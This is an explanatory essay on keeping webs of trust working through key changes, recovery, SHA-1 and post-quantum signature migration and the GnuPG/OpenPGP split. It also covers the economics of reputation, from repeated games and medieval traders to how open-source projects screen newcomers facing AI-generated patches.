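Ben can use his old key to sign a statement that names the new one. People have long published such statements as letters for their correspondents to read. *OpenPGP Key Replacement* (Shaw and Gallagher, 2026) proposes a version that software can process. Ben uses the old key to sign a note naming its replacement, and the new key to sign a note naming the key it replaces. If the two notes match, Ana's software links both keys to the same person, and a vouch for the old key carries over to the new one. The software must count the two keys as one in the web of trust, because otherwise Ben could count as two introducers.

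Ana's software needs both notes. If a note signed with the new key were enough, anybody could create a key, claim that it replaced Ben's and inherit his vouches. If a note signed with the old key were enough, Ben could name a stranger's key as the replacement for his own and take credit for whatever the stranger had signed. A single note only helps software find the new key, and Shaw and Gallagher forbid programs to treat it as a vouch.

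Trust passed to the new key in this way lasts only as long as the certification behind it. If Ben's certification of Deniz's old key expires, her new key loses that support too. Shaw and Gallagher therefore recommend looking for other paths to the new key, and Deniz would be wise to ask Ben for a fresh signature.

Shaw and Gallagher's method suits an orderly change of key better than a theft. A thief who has copied Ben's old private key can use it to sign a note naming his own key as the replacement, then sign the matching note with that key. Ben can stop him by revoking the old key as stolen, because software then ignores any replacement named for it. But that includes Ben's real new key, so he has to collect his vouches again. Shaw and Gallagher's draft of May 2026 listed two early implementations, both limited to reading and writing the notes.

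### Committing to the next key in advance

Ben can prevent a thief from naming his successor key by choosing it in advance. He generates two key pairs at the start. He uses the first and locks the second away, publishing only a digest of its public key. When he wants to change keys, he publishes the second public key, which everyone can check against the digest, and adds a digest of a third.

A thief who copies Ben's first private key can sign messages as Ben, but can't move Ben's friends to a new key, because no key the thief creates will match the digest. Ben can regain control by using the second key. Designers of decentralised identifiers call this scheme pre-rotation.

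Pre-rotation fails if Ben keeps both private keys on the same laptop, or loses the second one. His friends also all have to see the same sequence of digests. A thief could give someone who has never dealt with Ben a false history containing a different digest, so Ben needs a public record of the sequence, like the logs messaging companies keep of their users' keys.

The trust graph proposed for kernel developers uses lasting labels, which also let Emre change keys without losing Deniz's vouch. But whoever can edit the list of keys under a label controls the label. If a company hosts the list, Ana has to trust the company. If the current key is enough to change the list, a thief who copies that key can lock Emre out, unless Emre has committed to the next key in advance.

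### Recovery by friends

If a fire destroys all Ben's keys, he has nothing left to sign with. He can prepare for this by dividing a backup of his key among five friends so that any three of them can restore it.

In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, software turns the secret into a number and draws a random curve, in this case a parabola, that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each friend gets one point on the curve. If the secret were 7 and the curve were y = 7 + 2x + 3x², the first three friends would get the heights 12, 23 and 40 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Three points determine a parabola, so together these friends could work out that it crosses the axis at 7. Two points are not enough, because many parabolas pass through them. Real programs do the arithmetic with remainders, which ensures that two friends learn nothing about the secret.

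The friends could instead sign a statement that a new key is Ben's. This is better after a theft, when restoring the old key would be pointless. Either way, three friends have to act, so a thief would have to deceive three of them.

Suppose Ben can reach each friend with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least three is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

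If a thief can deceive each friend with probability 0.1, also independently, the same calculation gives him a chance of only 0.9%.

But the thief will probably try the same trick on all five friends. Suppose one thief in ten has a clone of Ben's voice good enough to fool each friend 70% of the time, while the other nine fool each friend one time in thirty. On average, thieves still fool each friend 10% of the time, but a thief's chance of success rises to 8.4%.

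| Friends needed | Ben recovers his key | Thief succeeds, friends deceived independently | Thief succeeds, some thieves have a good clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 5.3% |

Requiring a fourth friend would make recovery much harder for Ben and still leave a thief a 5.3% chance. It would help more if the friends didn't rely on his voice, but called him back on a number they already have or asked for a code word he has agreed separately with each of them. The software could also tell all five friends about an attempt and hold it for a week, so that any one of them who reaches the real Ben can stop it.

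### Signatures made with SHA-1

A signature vouching for someone's key can become unsafe even if the key never changes. For many years, PGP programs commonly used the digest function SHA-1 when one person signed another's key. In January 2020, the cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin showed that they could create two PGP keys with different names and matching SHA-1 digests. An attacker could therefore get one key signed and copy the signature to the other.

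GnuPG's developers had already responded in November 2019 by making their program ignore SHA-1 signatures dated after 19 January 2019 on other people's keys. It continued to accept older ones. The cut-off is reasonable because this attack needs an honest signer, whose software writes the true date.

When a program stops accepting a signature, the web loses a link. The kernel developers' web dates from 2011, when SHA-1 was still in common use. A developer whose only path to Torvalds includes a rejected signature loses that path, although every key on it may still be safe. The signer can restore the path by signing again with a newer hash function. If the signer has left the project or lost the key, the developer has to find another signer.

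Retiring an algorithm also requires programs to enforce the new rule correctly. Openwall (2025) lists a flaw through which GnuPG "may downgrade digest algorithm to SHA1" when it checks signatures on keys.

### What a quantum computer would do to signatures

PGP's traditional keys rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them, so its operator could compute Deniz's private key from her public key without access to her laptop.

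Secrets are already in danger, because someone can record Ana's encrypted mail today and read it when such a machine exists. Signatures don't have this problem, because a forgery made in 2035 can't deceive Ana in 2026. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* explains that the threat to signatures lies in the future, but that people have to replace them before the machine arrives.

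They can't easily do it afterwards. After an attacker becomes able to compute private keys, he can certify an impostor in Deniz's name and put any date he likes on the signature. A cut-off like the one for SHA-1 wouldn't help, because he wouldn't need an honest signer. He could also sign a note naming his own key as the replacement for Deniz's. Members would then have to meet and start again, because they could no longer use their old keys to vouch for the new ones.

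Pre-rotation would give Ben some protection. A quantum computer needs a public key to attack it, and nobody has seen Ben's second public key, only its digest. Digests resist quantum computers much better than today's public keys do. But he exposes the second key as soon as he uses it, so it should belong to an algorithm that a quantum computer can't break. He can publish its digest now, even if Ana's program can't yet check that algorithm's signatures.

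### The new OpenPGP signatures

*Post-Quantum Cryptography in OpenPGP* (RFC 9980; Kousidis, Roth and colleagues, May 2026) extends the OpenPGP standard with post-quantum algorithms and defines two kinds of signature.

A composite signature combines a traditional signature with one made by ML-DSA, a newer algorithm based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The software accepts it only if both parts are valid, so a forger has to break both. This protects Ana if a quantum computer defeats the traditional part, or if a mathematician finds a weakness in ML-DSA before such a computer exists.

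The other kind, SLH-DSA, relies only on digest functions. Cryptographers have more confidence in these, so Kousidis and colleagues allow SLH-DSA to be used on its own. Its disadvantage is that its signatures are large.

| Signature scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Must programs support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a common traditional scheme | 32 | 64 | Already in use |
| ML-DSA-65 with Ed25519 | 1,984 | 3,373 | Yes |
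| ML-DSA-87 with Ed448 | 2,649 | 4,741 | Recommended |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Optional |
| SLH-DSA-128f, faster to sign | 32 | 17,088 | Optional |
| SLH-DSA-256s, higher security | 64 | 29,792 | Optional |

The 870 signatures from a key-signing party of thirty would take up about 56 kilobytes with Ed25519, 2.9 megabytes with the required composite scheme and 6.8 megabytes with the smallest version of SLH-DSA. A laptop can handle any of these, but larger signatures would make it easier to flood a keyserver because each junk signature would take up more space.

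The most important requirement for a web of trust is that the new signature algorithms work only with version 6 keys, while most people who joined a web years ago have version 4 keys. Ben can protect his mail by adding a post-quantum encryption subkey to his old key, which lets him keep all his vouches, but to protect his signatures he has to create a new primary key with a new fingerprint. Every member who wants quantum-resistant vouches therefore has to replace their primary key, which breaks their existing vouches.

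Kousidis and colleagues advise members to generate fresh secrets for the new keys instead of reusing old ones. During the transition, Ben may sign each message twice, once with each key, so that friends with old software can still check it. But if Ana's program follows the standard's general rule, one valid signature is enough. An attacker with a quantum computer could then forge the traditional signature and leave out the other. Kousidis and colleagues therefore allow Ana's program to ignore Ben's traditional signatures once it knows that he has a post-quantum key. A composite signature doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can separate its parts and pass one off as a complete signature.

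### Deadlines

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets deadlines for the US government's most important systems. According to The Hacker News (2026), agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how these systems exchange encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. The previous target for both was 2035. National security systems follow a separate timetable.

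Google aims to finish its own migration by 2029 and has given authentication, which includes signatures, a higher priority. PostQuantum reports that the internet company Cloudflare has adopted the same date. It also describes a transition report in which NIST, the US standards institute, discourages the older public-key schemes after 2030 and disallows them after 2035.

These dates are deadlines for finishing the work, not predictions of when a quantum computer will break a key. An organisation that wants a safety margin will choose an early date even if it thinks such a computer is unlikely to exist by then. None of these deadlines binds volunteers like Deniz, but they can still affect her, because suppliers that have to support the new algorithms for governments may stop maintaining the old ones.

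Google based its date on progress in quantum hardware and quantum error correction, and on new estimates of the resources needed for factoring. It did not cite codebreaking by AI. The Hacker News describes the American order as a response to concern that adversaries may record data now and decrypt it later. The earlier deadlines are therefore not evidence that AI has weakened any signature algorithm.

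AI could still help someone find a mathematical shortcut for breaking these algorithms. A shortcut against lattices would be especially awkward, because so many organisations are moving to algorithms based on them. Ben's composite signatures would remain safe as long as no quantum computer could break the traditional part. If both parts were broken, he would need SLH-DSA, so programs have a good reason to support it even though it is optional.

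### How much of a web survives a migration

Suppose each member changes keys in time with probability p, independently of the others, and that those who do also renew the signatures they have made. A path of k links joins k + 1 people, including Ana and Emre at the ends. All of them have to act, so the path survives with probability p^(k+1). With p = 0.8 and k = 5, that is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

More paths help if they run through different people. With m such paths, the chance that at least one survives is

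p² × (1 − (1 − p^(k−1))^m).

The p² is the chance that Ana and Emre, who are on every path, have both acted. The rest of the formula is the chance that, on at least one path, everybody in between has acted.

| Separate paths | Five links each | Two links each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 51% |
| 2 | 42% | 61% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 10 | 64% | 64% |

Three short paths do almost as well as ten long ones. Adding more paths cannot raise the figure above 64%, because Ana and Emre must both change their own keys. If p rose to 0.95, a single five-link path would survive 74% of the time and the ceiling would be 90%. Reminding people to change keys may therefore achieve more than collecting extra signatures.

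Members' decisions won't really be independent. Friends who sign keys at the same meeting may remind one another, which would keep paths within their group intact. But if their software supplier is late with the new algorithms, all its users will miss the deadline.

### Timestamps that preserve old signatures

Members can save some of the old evidence by proving when they made it. The signer's software writes the date inside a PGP signature, so anyone who has the private key can write any date. A timestamp from an independent service shows that a signature already existed on a particular day.

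Suppose Ben sends such a service a digest of his certification of Deniz's key. The service combines it with other people's digests, as in a key transparency log, and publishes the combined digest in several places where nobody can later alter it. Years later, Ben can show the few intermediate digests that connect his signature to the published digest. If he got the timestamp before a quantum computer could break his key, Ana can still accept the old signature. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a new certification with an old date, but couldn't connect it to a digest the service had already published.

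The same precaution would preserve the notes that link an old key to its replacement. It also limits the damage from an ordinary key theft, because signatures that can be shown to predate the theft remain good evidence. If the timestamp's digest function begins to look weak, Ben has to get a new timestamp before anyone can forge the old one. The new timestamp must use a newer function and cover both the original signature and the old timestamp.

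A timestamp shows that a signature is old, but not that Ben checked Deniz's passport properly or that she still controls the key. The trust rules of GnuPG and Sequoia don't consider outside timestamps, so using them would require more software. The security researcher Peter Gutmann has a related complaint. According to *Responses to gpg.fail* (Brockmeier, 2026), he wants PGP signatures to work over longer periods, apparently after struggling to find unexpired keys for checking Linux software.

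### Two incompatible standards

A split between developers has made migration harder. On 6 September 2022 GnuPG's developers announced that they would follow an earlier draft of the new OpenPGP standard instead of the version the rest of the working group had agreed on. They now call their version LibrePGP. The working group changed several version numbers from 5 to 6 to avoid giving one number two meanings.

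Each side blames the other. On GnuPG's website, aheinecke (2025) argued that GnuPG and OpenPGP were mature and needed only small updates, and that competition from Sequoia had divided the community without producing innovation. According to OpenPGP's website, GnuPG now produces formats that most other programs can't read, and many users don't realise this.

The split leaves GnuPG without the version 6 keys that the new signatures require. Koch (2026) listed post-quantum encryption as a main feature of the 2.5 series in the July announcement, *GnuPG 2.5.21 released*, and said the older 2.4 series would get no more updates. Ana can protect her mail with GnuPG's post-quantum encryption, but if Deniz moves to a composite signing key, her GnuPG can't use it. Deniz may have to keep an old key for friends like Ana and a new one for everyone else. Shaw and Gallagher's notes allow for this by letting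 Deniz name a preferred key without revoking the old one.

Linux distributors have tried to limit the damage with FreePG, a set of changes to GnuPG that turns off the non-standard formats. In an exchange with Gallagher in *FreePG and Fedora* (2026), Jakub Jelen of Red Hat pointed out that this would prevent users from accidentally creating incompatible keys but wouldn't let GnuPG read the new standard ones. Gallagher expected distributors to adopt the 2.5 series eventually because they couldn't keep adding security fixes to 2.4 themselves.

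Some projects are moving to other programs. Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026) would have this version of Linux use Sequoia to check signatures on source code, so that developers could sign with the new algorithms. In Foxboron's discussion, a kernel.org administrator hoped to have a way to end the kernel's dependence on OpenPGP by mid-2026. But in early October, the kernel's maintainers had not yet reviewed a working version of the proposed replacement for their web of trust.

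### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

A bug can let an attacker bypass a signature check without breaking any algorithm. In December 2025, Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented 14 flaws in encryption and signing programs, 11 of which affected GnuPG. One could corrupt memory and might have let an attacker run their own code. Another could make GnuPG or Sequoia appear to confirm a signature on text an attacker had substituted.

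Developers disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Werner Koch, who created GnuPG, considered the memory bug the only serious one, and had fixed it in the 2.5 series in November. Jacob Bachmeyer, a participant on a security mailing list, described most of the rest as edge cases. He said an experienced user would notice something wrong with an attack using a fake prompt. Groves replied, "to be honest, it'd get me". Neal Walfield of Sequoia said the attack on his program required incorrect use, but acknowledged that the researchers had found a real bug.

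On webs of trust, Groves has the better argument, because they depend on non-experts checking signatures correctly. Still, bugs like these are easier to fix than a broken algorithm. Once Ana installs a corrected version, her key and her friends' vouches are as good as before, unless an attacker has already used a bug to steal a key. But she first has to hear about the new version, and Brockmeier found no announcement of GnuPG 2.4.9, which came out three days after the researchers' talk.

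AI is already making this kind of repair harder. In a comment on Brockmeier's article, a co-founder of Sequoia wrote that the project received several reports of security flaws every week, almost all generated with AI. Most were convincing but wrong, and he couldn't respond to most of the reports, so a report of a real flaw could easily go unread.

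## Why members keep faith, and how capability growth alters the incentive

Ana may have good evidence that Emre's key is his and that he is a real person with only one account on the marketplace. But whether he delivers the van also depends on what he stands to gain or lose. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) compares a valuable relationship to a bond that a person forfeits by cheating. A short calculation shows when this bond is large enough to keep someone honest, and how new technology can make it too small.

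### When honesty pays

Suppose Emre buys a translation from Deniz every month. He can pay for it or keep the text without paying, and she can do careful work or send him something useless. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single month each of them gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but they both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. The calculation uses four quantities:

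- T, the temptation, is what Emre gets in a month when he cheats and Deniz is honest.
- R, the reward, is what he gets when both are honest.
- P, the punishment, is what he gets when both cheat or they stop dealing with each other.
- δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much next month's gains count compared with this month's. It is lower if Emre is impatient or the relationship may end. If he is perfectly patient and there is always a 60% chance of another month's business, δ is 0.6.

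T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose Deniz retaliates permanently, so that if Emre cheats once, she never trusts him again. If he stays honest, his gains are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If he cheats now, he gets T this month and P in every later month, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good for him when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

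δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what Emre gains by cheating once. With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A relationship with δ = 0.6 therefore holds, because honesty is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 to Emre and cheating is worth 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5.

Now suppose Emre has access to Deniz's archive of past translations. The archive used to be of little use to anyone but Deniz, but Emre can now train a translation system on it and sell the system. If this raises T to 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Honesty is still worth 7.5, but cheating is now worth 10.5, so the same relationship, with δ = 0.6, fails.

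Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee honesty, because if each expects the other to cheat, both will. Permanent retaliation is also harsh, since one payment lost by a bank would end the relationship. And the calculation assumes that nobody knows which month will be the last. If Emre knows, he has no reason to pay in that month. Deniz can foresee this and has no reason to do careful work in that month either. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

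The payoffs can include feelings. If cheating a friend would hurt Emre as much as losing 3, T falls from 5 to 2, which is less than R, so he will be honest even if he never expects to see her again. With the archive at stake, T falls from 9 to 6 and the threshold is exactly 0.6, so his conscience is only just enough to keep him honest.

### What rapid change does to the numbers

New technology can change any of the four quantities. The table assumes that δ stays at 0.6.

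| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ that works | Does Emre stay honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The archive becomes worth stealing | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Emre can get translations elsewhere for almost nothing | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 | No |
| The archive becomes valuable, but so does working together | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.38 | Yes |

In the third row, where AI has taken over Deniz's work, the temptation is unchanged, but Emre has less to lose. If P rose to 3, Deniz's retaliation wouldn't hurt Emre, and the threshold would be 1, which no relationship that might end could meet.

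Deniz's own incentives may not have changed. She may still depend on him as a customer and have every reason to be honest, which can make it hard for her to see that he no longer has the same reason to be honest with her.

Change can also lower δ. If Emre thinks he will leave the business within a year, or that Deniz will, future orders matter less to him. But technology can raise δ by making it practical to deal more often. Suppose they replace each monthly order with four weekly ones, each a quarter of the size. All the payoffs shrink in proportion, so the threshold stays the same. But the rounds are closer together, so a δ of 0.6 per month becomes about 0.88 per week, which is above even the 0.75 needed when the archive was at stake. This works only if cheating on a weekly order gains him a quarter as much as cheating on a monthly one. More frequent orders wouldn't protect the archive,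 because he can copy all of it at once.

### When the whole community retaliates

Ana will probably never buy another van from Emre, so she can't punish him by taking her business elsewhere. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory to people who keep changing partners. If Emre cheats one member, other members sanction him, and this can keep him honest with people he meets only once.

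Kandori showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if members know only what has happened to themselves. A member who has been cheated starts cheating others, who do the same, until the cheating reaches the person who started it. But a mistake can set off the same chain. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori called such a system "brittle" because even a minor disturbance leads to a breakdown of honest trade. His other main result is more useful for a web of trust. If members carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, a community can sustain much more cooperation because members can retaliate specifically against the person who cheated.

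A simple extension of the earlier condition shows how much depends on information. Suppose a share q of Emre's future partners will know that he cheated and refuse to trust him, and he can cheat everyone else. He then stays honest only if

δ × q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If δ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, at least 56% of his future partners have to know. If the threshold rises to 0.75, 83% have to know. A fast-growing community may fall short even though its members are as honest as before, because newcomers haven't heard the old stories. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, accordingly associate exclusion with small groups whose members can observe one another's behaviour accurately.

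Members also need a reason to join a boycott. If Emre offers Carla a good deal after cheating Ana, Carla loses money by refusing him. In the scheme that Milgrom and colleagues describe, anyone who fails to punish a cheat can be punished too. The scheme requires still more information, because members have to know why Carla did or didn't deal with Emre.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Jewish merchants of the eleventh century called Maghribis because they came from the Muslim West. They traded across the Mediterranean and sold goods through agents in distant ports. An agent in Palermo could tell a merchant in Cairo that his goods had fetched a low price and keep the difference. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders prevented this by forming a coalition. Members hired only other members as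 agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. The coalition also did not punish an agent for cheating a known cheat.

In Greif's model, merchants keep to the boycott because hiring a boycotted agent would cost them more. An agent with a good name has a lot of future work to lose, so a merchant can keep him honest with modest pay. An agent whom others already refuse to hire has less to lose and needs higher pay to stay honest.

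One of Greif's cases concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Other merchants heard that he had embezzled a Maghribi's money, and he wrote that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. He also complained that nobody in the region would be his partner. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif cites, Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network afterwards. If so, the case shows a weakness of the system as well as a strength, because the boycott seems to have continued after the accusation failed.

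Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this history. They argued that the traders used Jewish and Muslim courts, formed legal partnerships, and did business with outsiders. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie said that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed.

In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif answered that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that the question was whether they could keep a distant agent honest. Among the sources his critics cited, he counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. The critics had also claimed that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law, but Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. In an earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions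 among the Maghribi Traders*, he reported that less than 1% of the surviving documents' content was about legal activity.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Merchants may rarely mention courts because the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make people pay, and the documents are discarded papers that survived in a Cairo synagogue, not a representative sample. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. Greif says that courts helped reputation to work by making misconduct public. Both sides therefore agree that reputation and courts existed together, but disagree about which did more to enforce contracts. The Maghribis are good evidence that a reputation among merchants mattered, but not that a web of trust can work without courts.

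### A judge who keeps records

A large community can't tell everyone about every deal. Milgrom and colleagues designed a model in which traders who never meet twice need only ask one person, a judge they call the law merchant. It works as follows:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has left a penalty unpaid.
2. If neither has, they trade.
3. If one cheats, the other can complain, but only if he consulted the judge first.
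4. The judge investigates and may order the cheat to pay compensation.
5. The cheat can refuse, but the judge records this and no one will trade honestly with him again.

The rule in step 3 gives traders a selfish reason to check on one another, and the compensation gives victims a reason to report. The cheat pays voluntarily because future trade is worth more to him than the money. The judge therefore has to set a penalty large enough to deter cheating but small enough that the cheat will still pay it.

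In one example, a trader earns 1 from an honest deal and 7 from cheating, consulting the judge costs 0.33, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Future trade is worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1, or about 6.03, to him. Cheating earns him 6 more than honesty, so a penalty of 6 is just enough to offset the gain, and he will pay it because future trade is worth slightly more. If cheating earned him 8, the penalty would have to be 7, and he would leave the community rather than pay it, even if the judge kept perfect records.

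The judge may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues showed that traders can resist a judge who demands money by threatening to falsely report an unpaid penalty, if they expect that anyone who pays him once will face repeated demands. They thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid penalty, and left that problem open. The same problem would arise for a company that sells reputation scores.

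The fairs held in the French region of Champagne in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries are poor evidence that records and the threat of lost trade were enough to keep merchants honest, although Milgrom and colleagues presented them as an example of such a system. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. Even the original article describes fairs that controlled who could enter and imprisoned cheats. The model is still a valid demonstration that records and the threat of lost trade could be enough.

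### Why newcomers have to pay

All these sanctions fail if Emre can drop his bad name and return under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. It describes an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members, in which a girl who said she was 15 had deceived the others for months. Many parents stopped posting after they found out. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

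In Friedman and Resnick's model, members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. They can see what others have done under their current names, but anyone can change names for free. Some members leave each round and newcomers replace them. If members trusted all newcomers, anyone could cheat, change names and start again. The solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". An established member sometimes cheats a newcomer, who has to be honest anyway, and from then on others treat the newcomer well. A cheat who changes names has to pay these dues again.

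If a tenth of members leave each round, established members need to do this in about 58% of rounds. The community then achieves about 95% of what it could if everybody were always honest. It loses the other 5% or so because people can easily take new names, and honest newcomers bear much of that loss.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a community with many members and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than mistreating every newcomer. It would be kinder to mistreat newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, when a newcomer might be the cheat returning under a new name. But in a large community somebody cheats, or does so by mistake, in almost every round, so newcomers would still be mistreated almost all the time.

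A newcomer's dues can take many forms. Newcomers who swapped cards for the game Magic online had to send theirs first and hope the established trader would reciprocate. A new seller on eBay may have to accept lower prices. The dues have to outweigh the gain from cheating once, so they must rise if technology makes cheating more profitable. Dues that consist of time spent may also become less effective, now that AI can write a year's worth of polite messages for almost nothing.

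An entry fee is simpler, but it affects rich and poor differently. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, a rich member minds losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one. In their model, a fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating would cost a poor member more than ten times what he could expect to gain by joining. A fee low enough for poor members to join wouldn't deter the rich.

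Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent anonymous name in each community. This was an early version of the personhood credential. It lets members trust newcomers from the start, but it restores only the threat of losing a reputation, which doesn't deter someone who no longer needs one.

### Deposits and escrow

A deposit that Emre forfeits if he cheats reduces T by the size of the deposit. In the archive example, with T = 9 and δ = 0.6, a deposit of 3 is just enough to keep him honest. A deposit has the same effect as the conscience described earlier, but Deniz can see it. In a one-off deal, where δ is 0, Emre would have to deposit 6.

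With a deposit, somebody has to decide whether he cheated. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a disadvantage compared with entry fees, which need no judge. Whoever holds the deposit might keep it, and Deniz might make a false complaint to get it.

Deposits also become outdated. If Emre deposited 3 when cheating would have gained him 9, and a better system later makes the archive worth 20, the deposit no longer deters him. Deniz has to ask for more before the value rises, because afterwards Emre can refuse and take the archive. If Emre becomes rich, he can afford a larger deposit but will also mind losing it less.

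Escrow suits the sale of the van. Ana pays a third party, who passes the money to Emre only after the van arrives. Emre can't take her money and disappear, so she doesn't have to rely on him wanting her business again. Friedman and Resnick point out that escrow adds significant costs to each transaction, which makes it less suitable for small deals.

Escrow works only if the third party can tell whether Emre has kept his side of the bargain. It's easy to tell that a van is missing, harder to find a hidden fault in its engine, and harder still to check a long piece of software whose author understands it much better than the examiner does. Escrow also protects only what the third party holds. If Emre makes his profit by copying Deniz's archive, holding back his payment for a translation won't stop him.

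### Small first dealings and inspection

Starting with small deals limits what Ana can lose while she finds out how Emre behaves. It can also discourage cheaters from taking a new name, because they would have to go back to small deals. Friedman and Resnick's results suggest that starting small wastes more than letting established members collect dues, since nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

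A record of small deals mostly shows that honesty was in a member's interest at that size. Where the work can be divided, keeping each deal small is therefore safer than treating a run of small deals as a qualification for a large one. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, which accounts for the mistakes that Kandori's model leaves out, also links community dealings with low stakes, such as advice and job recommendations.

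Inspection helps by shortening the time in which cheating goes unnoticed. If Emre can cheat for k rounds before Deniz finds out, honesty pays only when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose δ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Emre stays honest if she would find out within three rounds, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but not if she would need four, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. If they can inspect each other's accounts every month, neither has to wait for a rumour.

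Mutual inspection can become one-sided even if neither party breaks the agreement. Emre might acquire software that finds every irregularity in Deniz's accounts while his own accounts become too complicated for her to follow. She could hire an expert or insist that he keep records she can understand, but both cost money, and he may say that simpler records would slow him down. He may also have good reasons to keep some things private, such as other customers' documents. Even with perfect inspection, she would learn only what he has done, and if he no longer needs her, he may not care that she knows.

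### Commitments made before power shifts

Suppose Deniz expects that in a year Emre will no longer need her, so P will rise to 3, the same as R. He will then gain 2 at once by cheating and lose nothing later. No amount of future business can offset that gain, so he will have reason to keep faith only if cheating makes him lose at least 2 in some other way.

He could promise today to treat her fairly next year, and he may mean it. But once he can do without her, the promise binds him only through his conscience and his reputation with other people. A commitment helps more if he gives something up while he still needs her. He could place a deposit of more than 2 with someone he can't pressure, or they could store the archive so that opening it takes both their keys.

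Emre has a reason to commit now, because otherwise Deniz might stop working with him. Next year he won't have that reason. If he doesn't commit, she may want to end the relationship while losing her would still hurt him, or cheat him before he can cheat her. Expecting a shift in power can therefore damage trust before the shift happens, even if Emre would have kept his word.

Commitments have limits too. Requiring two keys protects the archive only until he can build an equally good archive or trick Deniz into using her key. If he gives her a share of his future profits, he still controls the accounts that show how large they are. A contract works only if a court can seize his property. Deniz should therefore ask what would still bind him if he became much richer and better informed than she is, and prefer arrangements that don't depend on his continued cooperation.

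Medieval merchants faced a version of this problem. Towns often couldn't enforce a judgment against a trader who had left, so in Milgrom and colleagues' account, merchants relied on the threat of lost trade to keep each other honest. States later gained the power to seize property and imprison debtors over a wider area. This works even on a trader who no longer needs the others, but only if the state's power is greater than his. If Emre can move his business beyond the court's reach, or influence the people who run the court, Deniz can rely only on Emre's conscience.

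## How open-source projects admit newcomers and hand over authority

Open-source projects can rarely go to court when someone lets them down. They publish their source code for anyone to use and change, their licences usually disclaim any warranty, and many of their contributors are volunteers who have never met. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. On GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, a stranger proposes a change by opening a "pull request". Someone whose changes are good may eventually become a maintainer.

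### When a patch took effort

Until recently, a patch (a proposed change to the code) was decent evidence that its author cared about the project, because writing one took work. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, says in *Vouch* (2026, written as mitchellh) that this effort filtered out many poor contributions and was enough screening for his projects for more than 20 years.

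Suppose a fix takes five hours to write. Deniz needs it for her own work and would spend up to ten hours on it, while someone who only wants a line on his CV would spend one, so only Deniz sends a patch. If an AI system can produce a plausible patch in ten minutes, both of them will send one. Even five hours of work showed only that the sender valued the result more than the time it took, not that they were acting in good faith.

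Reviewing a patch takes as long as it did before. Suppose a maintainer can review ten patches a week, and ten arrive, of which seven are good. If AI adds 60 careless ones and she picks ten at random, she will find one good patch on average. If AI also doubles the number of good patches, she will still average fewer than two.

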